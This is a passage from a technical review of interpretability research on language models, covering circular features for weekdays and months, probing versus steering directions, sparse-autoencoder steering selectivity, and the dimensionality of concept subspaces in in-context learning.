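Mackey and colleagues then studied Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B, using a linear map that translates activations into likely output tokens. In Qwen, the tangent part gave better readings than the full activation on five of six tests and equally good readings on the sixth, which used poetry. In OLMo, the remainder gave better readings for intermediate results in arithmetic. In LLaMA, both parts did worse on these results than the full activation. They conclude that linear components carry most of the interpretable content. But the linear map may favour such components, so this is weaker evidence than the test on the small network.

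A two-dimensional feature can also pass as linear in this test, because the projection does not count dimensions. If the radius of the day circle can vary with intensity, as Engels and colleagues found in their clusters, then moving away from the centre also leads to a possible activation. The direction (1, 0, 0) in the example then belongs to the tangent space, so the projection keeps the day as well. Mackey and colleagues present the projection as a heuristic and say they cannot guarantee it will separate out every curved component.

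### One circular feature or several separate directions

A circle can also arise from features that each have only one direction. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder to compress lists recording which of 10,000 words occur in a passage. Each word is a yes-or-no feature with one direction. With 1,000 dimensions available, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle when projected onto their two leading components.

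The months form a circle because neighbouring months appear in the same passage more often than distant ones. If the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the principal components of the data are waves around the year. When the correlation falls off smoothly with distance, the strongest waves that distinguish the months are a cosine and a sine with one cycle per year, which together place the months on a circle. PCA on the word lists, with no network involved, also produced a circle.

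The arrangement also helps the autoencoder represent the features in fewer dimensions. Interference from "December" helps it reconstruct "Christmas", whereas in the usual account of superposition, interference between features is noise. Prieto and colleagues also trained autoencoders on twelve artificial features with circular correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the feature directions formed a circle. With six to ten dimensions, an autoencoder with a ReLU arranged them in opposite pairs, and with twelve dimensions each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

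Seven one-dimensional features that are never active together, with directions spaced evenly in a plane, produce seven points on a circle. The definition of irreducibility cannot distinguish these features from a single circular feature, because both indices depend only on where the points lie. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical.

Olah suggested that if a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for one continuous feature. Engels and colleagues had found a similar result in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" did.

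Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test with 22 clock times in Llama-3.1-8B. The time of day shifted the weekday's angle in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving the activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction by one to two hours.

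Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model represents the days of the week as seven separate states arranged in a circle. When a prompt was undecided between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed near one day's angle. In web text, the context shifted all seven days together and hardly rotated them. Moving the activation around the circle in an early layer changed the model's output in seven steps instead of smoothly. They point out that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

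On this evidence, weekdays are more likely to be represented by seven directions that lie close to a common plane than by a single continuous feature. The representation has rank at least two in either case.

### What the circles are evidence against

Researchers disagree about whether such findings refute the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues say circles and spirals are counterexamples to the strong hypothesis, showing that not all features have linear representations. Engels and colleagues say they dispute only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. They call their circles linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Modell likewise considers curved manifolds compatible with both the hypothesis and superposition.

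The disagreement is mostly about which label a readout has to predict. Lee and colleagues propose that a feature is linearly represented if a linear map predicts its label closely enough. Days of the week that lie on a circle in a plane meet this definition if the label is the pair of coordinates on the circle, but not if it is the day's number from 1 to 7, even though the activations are the same. If the day of the week is one concept rather than seven, the circles are evidence against the assumption that each concept has exactly one direction.

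Csordás and colleagues, whom Lee and colleagues also cite, found a more serious challenge to linearity. They showed that a type of recurrent network, not a transformer, encoded a token's position in a sequence by the length of a vector, so that different positions lay on different concentric shells. Olah's account of linearity requires length to stand for intensity, which it cannot do if changing the length changes the meaning.

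### How common these cases are

Few clear cases are known. Engels and colleagues found three among the roughly 500 clusters they inspected in GPT-2-small and two among about 2,000 in Mistral 7B. They do not know why they found so few. Multi-dimensional features may be rare, the clustering may have missed them, or people may not recognise what some high-scoring clusters represent. The search also covered only two-dimensional planes, so it could have missed features that need three or more dimensions.

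Lee and colleagues compiled a table of findings with twelve entries for linear representations and five for other shapes. Those five cover token position, days and months, numbers, the periodic table, and a group with handwritten digits and the token "an". These counts are not an estimate of how common such shapes are among all concepts, because researchers chose many of the concepts for their known order or cycle. The linear entries include sentiment, grammatical number and word forms. None of the other five involves a concept like the tense, voice, sentiment and domain that Mueller and colleagues probed.

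## Whether changing one direction is enough to change a concept

A probe can read a concept from a direction that has no effect on what the model does. Lee and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of claim about linear representations. A claim about formation, the only kind that probes test, is that the activations contain the concept in a linearly readable form. A claim about use is that changing this part of the activations changes the output in the way that changing the concept would.

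Suppose past tense adds 2 to each of three coordinates. Later layers use the first coordinate to set the verb's form and the second to set time expressions such as "yesterday", and they ignore the third. A probe on any one of the coordinates detects tense. Changing the third has no effect on the output, changing the first affects only the verbs, and moving along the single direction (1, 1, 0) affects both verbs and time expressions. One direction is therefore enough to control tense here, but some directions that detect tense don't control it.

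### The best probe is not the best steering vector

Steering usually means adding a multiple of a vector to the activations while the model runs. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses of a direction along a continuous family,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference of the class means and Σ describes how activations vary within a class. A small λ gives a direction that separates the classes well because it cancels shared noise. A large λ gives the difference of means.

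In the earlier example, where correctness changes only the first of two coordinates that share the same noise, the formula gives a direction proportional to (1 + λ, −1). When λ is near zero, the direction is close to (1, −1), the ideal probe, but steering along it also lowers the second coordinate. As λ grows, the direction approaches (1, 0), the change that correctness makes.

Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Stronger steering increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so they compared directions at strengths that changed next-token predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. At the main layer, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was, for both concepts in all three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best range for steering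 was level with the best range for probing or nearer the difference of means. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matching texts for probing and steering.

A low-scoring probe may also find a direction that the model hardly uses. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports three attempts to change how often models give up an answer by removing a direction from their activations. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, though the first score was significantly better than chance. Removing a direction with a score of 0.778 lowered the rate by 4.8 percentage points. Three cases are too few to establish a threshold, but they show that a significant probe result does not guarantee that the direction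 influences behaviour.

### Steering one SAE feature at a time

Mueller and colleagues ran steering experiments to test whether a single SAE feature can control a concept without disturbing others. For each of their eleven labels, they took the feature that correlates most strongly with it and set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data. They converted the features back into an activation vector and added the part of the original vector missing from the SAE's reconstruction, so that reconstruction errors would not affect the result. They then used a probe on the final layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every label.

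Write S_ij for the size of the change in label j when they steer the feature for label i. They define two scores:

- **Selectivity** is S_ii divided by the sum of S_ij over the labels j of other concepts. It is high if the feature mostly affects its own label.
- **Independence** is S_ii divided by the sum of S_ji over the same labels. It is high if mostly its own feature affects the label.

Other values of the same concept do not count, since raising "science" has to lower "news". Both scores can exceed 1. With a correlation of 0.1 between science and positive sentiment in the training data, the averages were:

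| SAE | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| SSAE | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Each label is compared with seven to nine labels from other concepts, eight on average. A selectivity of 0.84 therefore means the intended effect is roughly seven times as large as a typical unintended one, and 0.29 means a little over twice as large. Steering raised the intended label in every kind of SAE, so changing one feature is enough to change a concept, but it usually changes several others too.

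Mueller and colleagues had expected high selectivity because most features in these SAEs predict only one concept, but a feature that responds to one concept can still affect many. The strength of the intervention may contribute to these wider effects, since five times the maximum is far outside the feature's normal range. The experiments steer only one feature per label, so they don't show whether a second feature for the same concept would help.

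### Effects that add up and still spill over

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether steering two features at once changes a label by the sum of the changes from steering each alone, a property they call disjointness. They steered pairs of features for different concepts at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum. The sums predicted the combined effects with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00.

Additive effects are compatible with poor selectivity. Suppose that two features change the log-odds as follows:

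| Steered feature | Past tense | Positive sentiment | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | +3 | +2 | +2 |
| Positive sentiment | +1.5 | +3 | +1 |
| Both | +4.5 | +5 | +3 |

The effects add exactly, but the past-tense feature has a selectivity of only 3/(2 + 2) = 0.75. Effects add at least approximately when the layers between the intervention and the measurement act roughly linearly. If a steering vector v changes label j by u_j · v, the changes from two vectors add. Selectivity requires u_j · v to be close to zero for every concept except the one being steered, which additivity does not ensure.

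For SSAEs, the additivity follows from the set-up. Mueller and colleagues trained them on the final layer, which is also the probe's layer, and a linear probe always gives additive changes in that case. The result is more informative for the Top-K and ReLU SAEs, because several layers separate their features from the probe. Even for these SAEs, the probe's logit is only a stand-in for the text the model would write.

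The effect of steering also depends on which feature is chosen. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to a concept in the input, from output features, which promote it in the output. They found output features much more effective for steering. Features that scored well only as input features had little effect, even when they looked relevant. Choosing a feature by its correlation with a label favours input features.

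Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments with gradient attribution. They multiplied each feature's value by the rate at which the final probe's logit changes with it, averaged the product over examples, and picked the feature with the highest average. The effects on the log-odds were generally much larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower. Gradient attribution ranks features by their estimated effect on the target and doesn't account for effects on other concepts.

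*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Features whose directions resemble the probe's direction steer about equally well, so the paper proposes adding these split features to the selection. If these features all point in nearly the same direction, a gain from using several of them does not show that the concept needs several dimensions.

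### How many directions affect the output

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how many directions influence a model's output at all. They express a concept as a set of words, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal, and ask how much their total probability rises when one adds a small vector v to an activation. To a first approximation, the rise is the product of three factors:

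- **Capacity:** how strongly moving along v changes the output in general.
- **Responsiveness:** how much room the context leaves for the concept's words. It is low if they are nearly impossible or already almost certain.
- **Alignment:** how well the change favours the concept's words over others.

One study tested 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that the capacity to affect the output was concentrated in few directions. The median number of directions, measured by the participation ratio, ranged from 23 in Qwen-2.5-7B to 47 in Llama-3.1-8B, or 0.7–1.2% of the hidden size. The number rose from 8–13 in early layers to 37–97 in late ones, and the directions changed with the context. These counts include directions that affect any part of the output, so they do not measure the dimension of a concept.

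For one concept in one context, a single direction accounts for the whole first-order effect of changing the activation. The total probability of the concept's words is one number, so its gradient with respect to the activation is a single vector, g. Adding a small vector v to the activation changes that probability by about g · v, so only the component of v along g has a first-order effect. As with a yes-or-no probe, a second direction can matter only if the gradient differs between contexts or the change is too large for the approximation.

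Shafran and Geva found that the gradient, the direction that best promotes a concept, varied substantially between contexts. A vector that promotes a concept in one context can suppress it in another. This is evidence that one fixed direction does not control a concept equally well in every context. However, some of the variation may arise because different contexts allow different words for the same concept.

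Probe directions had 38% more capacity than random directions, and differences of means had 90% more. Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the directions with high capacity, excluding most of the activation space. Steering improved by 17–118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%.

### A subspace of 73 dimensions for in-context learning

A larger subspace appears in work on in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, gave Llama-3-8B twelve examples of a relation, such as countries with their capitals, followed by a new query. In a corrupted version of the prompt, the examples no longer followed a consistent relation. They then copied part of the activation at layer 30 from the clean run into the corrupted one and checked whether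 the model gave the right answer:

| Part of the activation copied | Accuracy | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 0% |
| Subspace of 73 dimensions | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| All 4,096 dimensions | 65.5% | 98.1% |

The recovery rate is the share of the accuracy gap between clean and corrupted prompts that copying restores. The clean prompt gives 66.0%, so for the subspace it is

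(60.5 − 40.0) / (66.0 − 40.0) = 78.8%.

The model still answers 39.5% of the questions wrongly after this change. The subspace accounts for 78.8% of a 26-point gap.

To find the subspace, Tang and colleagues used 34 relations and computed the covariance between the activations and the vectors the model uses to score the first token of each correct answer. A singular value decomposition sorts the directions in activation space by how strongly they covary with these vectors. The researchers kept the fewest directions whose squared strengths add up to at least 98% of the total. This gave 68 to 74 dimensions, depending on the number of examples in the prompt, and 61 or 62 when they used more data to estimate the subspace.

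The number of dimensions depends on the 98% threshold. If each direction's squared strength were a fixed fraction of the previous one's, a spectrum that gives 73 dimensions at 98% would give 43 at 90% and 86 at 99%. Tang and colleagues say their results do not imply a single true rank. Finding the smallest sufficient subspace would require repeating the copying with fewer and fewer directions until recovery begins to fall.

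The number of relations does not explain the subspace's size either. A linear readout needs at most 33 directions to choose among 34 relations. In another experiment, the model had to infer from examples whether to translate into French or Spanish. A linear readout needs only one direction for that choice, but the same threshold selected 92 dimensions. Because the method finds directions that covary with answer tokens, the subspace probably contains information about particular answers as well as about the relation or the language.

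The location of the subspace matters more than its size. Tang and colleagues used the subspace to make the model follow a different relation and succeeded in 58.8% of cases. Random subspaces of the same rank succeeded in 2.3% and subspaces from unrelated tasks in 3.3%, about the same as no intervention (2.5%). But the remaining dimensions are sometimes useful. In a test that added the effect of twelve examples to a prompt without any, the remaining dimensions gave 58% accuracy, compared with about 66% for the subspace and 75% for the full prompt.

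### Alignment search chooses the size beforehand

Distributed alignment search finds a subspace by training it to control the model's behaviour. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it. The method works like this:

1. Choose a variable that the model might compute, such as whether a price exceeds a lower limit.
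2. Rotate the activation vectors for two inputs and exchange their first k coordinates.
3. Compare the model's answer with the answer it should give if only that variable had changed.
4. Adjust the rotation to make the two agree more often, and repeat.

With the rotation, the method is no longer limited to the original axes, but the researcher still has to choose k. *RAVEL* (2024), which evaluates methods for separating concepts, lists k as a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes training separate searches with different values of k and keeping the one with the best results. So k is again a budget, this time of directions. Success with k = 64 shows that 64 directions are enough, but not whether one would be.

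In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) made the size of the subspace adjustable during training. They asked Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters and a hidden size of 4,096, to say "yes" only if a price lay between two limits. In successful runs, each yes-or-no variable took up 5–10% of the dimensions, or about 200 to 400. The search stayed accurate as the subspace shrank, so these figures are upper bounds on the number needed.

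A large subspace can also control a variable by carrying more specific information. Geiger and colleagues found a perfect alignment for whether one word entails another, but they could split the representation into parts for the identities of the words. Exchanging the words changes whether the entailment holds, even if the network never represents entailment separately. With a larger k, the search can find more such substitutes.

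Allowing more dimensions also gives the search more room to fit chance patterns. In a model with random weights, Wu and colleagues found subspaces that matched the expected answers up to 69% of the time, but always giving the most common answer would have matched 66% of the time. These subspaces failed completely on new inputs and instructions, while those from the trained model kept working.

### Treating concept vectors as a distribution

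A probe's direction changes with its training data, so Zhao, Zhao and colleagues represent a concept as a distribution of vectors, which they call a Gaussian Concept Subspace (*Beyond Single Concept Vector*, 2024, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025). They studied 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town", and generated 10,000 descriptions for each, half of them about the concept. For each concept, they trained 1,000 probes, each on 2,000 descriptions drawn at random. They then fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the 1,000 probe vectors, with a separate mean and spread for each coordinate. New vectors can be drawn from this distribution.

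The cosine similarity between the trained probe vectors was mostly between 0.8 and 0.9. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a concept may have many facets and occupy a subspace, but sampling error alone could produce this much variation. If a concept had exactly one direction, and each probe vector were that unit vector plus independent noise of length 0.42, two probe vectors would have a cosine similarity of 1/(1 + 0.42²), or about 0.85. More training data would shrink this noise but not the differences between real facets of the concept.

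The distribution has some spread along every coordinate, so it extends in all d directions and does not give a number of dimensions either. It also treats the coordinates as independent, an assumption that depends on the choice of axes.

Zhao and colleagues told Llama-2-7B to write angry film reviews and tried to make them joyful by steering the model. They steered with a single vector, the average of vectors drawn from near the centre of the distribution. The averaged vector's best joyfulness score was 2.98, compared with 3.02 for one probe trained on all the data and 1.80 for the difference of means. The text was somewhat more fluent with the averaged vector than with the single probe when each was used at its best strength. The method may therefore give a more reliable direction, but the experiment does not test whether several directions control joyfulness better than one.

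### What would show that a second direction matters

To test whether a second direction helps, the two vectors must be added in proportions that differ between contexts, because a fixed sum of two vectors is just another vector. Take the earlier example of truth and negation, and suppose that adding v changes the model's log-odds of "true" by (1, 1.5) · v for affirmative statements and by (1, −1.5) · v for negated ones. Among fixed vectors of length 1, the best compromise is (1, 0), which raises the log-odds by 1 for both. Using (0.55, 0.83) for affirmative statements and (0.55, −0.83) for negated ones raises them by 1.80, so the second direction makes the effect 80% larger for vectors of the same length.

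The baseline is a random second direction, which in a model with a hidden size of 2,304 would typically capture only 1/48 of the part of the effect that (1, 0) misses. Even with the best proportions for each context, adding it would raise the effect only from 1 to 1.0005. A researcher should choose the directions and proportions on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another, because a search over many directions can find an apparent improvement by chance.

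Giving all vectors the same length is not enough to match their strength. Shafran and Geva show that the change in the model's predictions grows with the square of length times capacity. A random vector would therefore need to be about 1.9 times as long as a difference of means to change the output as much, so at equal length it is too weak a baseline. Sadeghi and Becker avoid this problem by matching the vectors' side effects on neutral text, though they warn that vectors that disrupt neutral text equally may not disrupt the task equally. How strength is measured might also help explain why the difference of means did well in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments but poorly in those of Zhao and colleagues, who compared vectors at the same nominal strengths.

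Even if a concept has only one direction, averaging two noisy estimates of it with a cosine similarity of 0.85 gives an estimate closer to the true direction and makes steering about 4% more effective. A fair test of whether a second direction helps should therefore compare the pair with a single direction fitted to all the data used for both estimates.

The interventions on weekday circles and the experiments on in-context learning do not meet this standard because they do not compare a subspace with a single direction. Mueller and colleagues' sentences would allow a direct test. One could steer positive sentiment with the best fixed combination of its ten features, then with a combination that varies by sentence, and compare the two methods when their side effects are equal.
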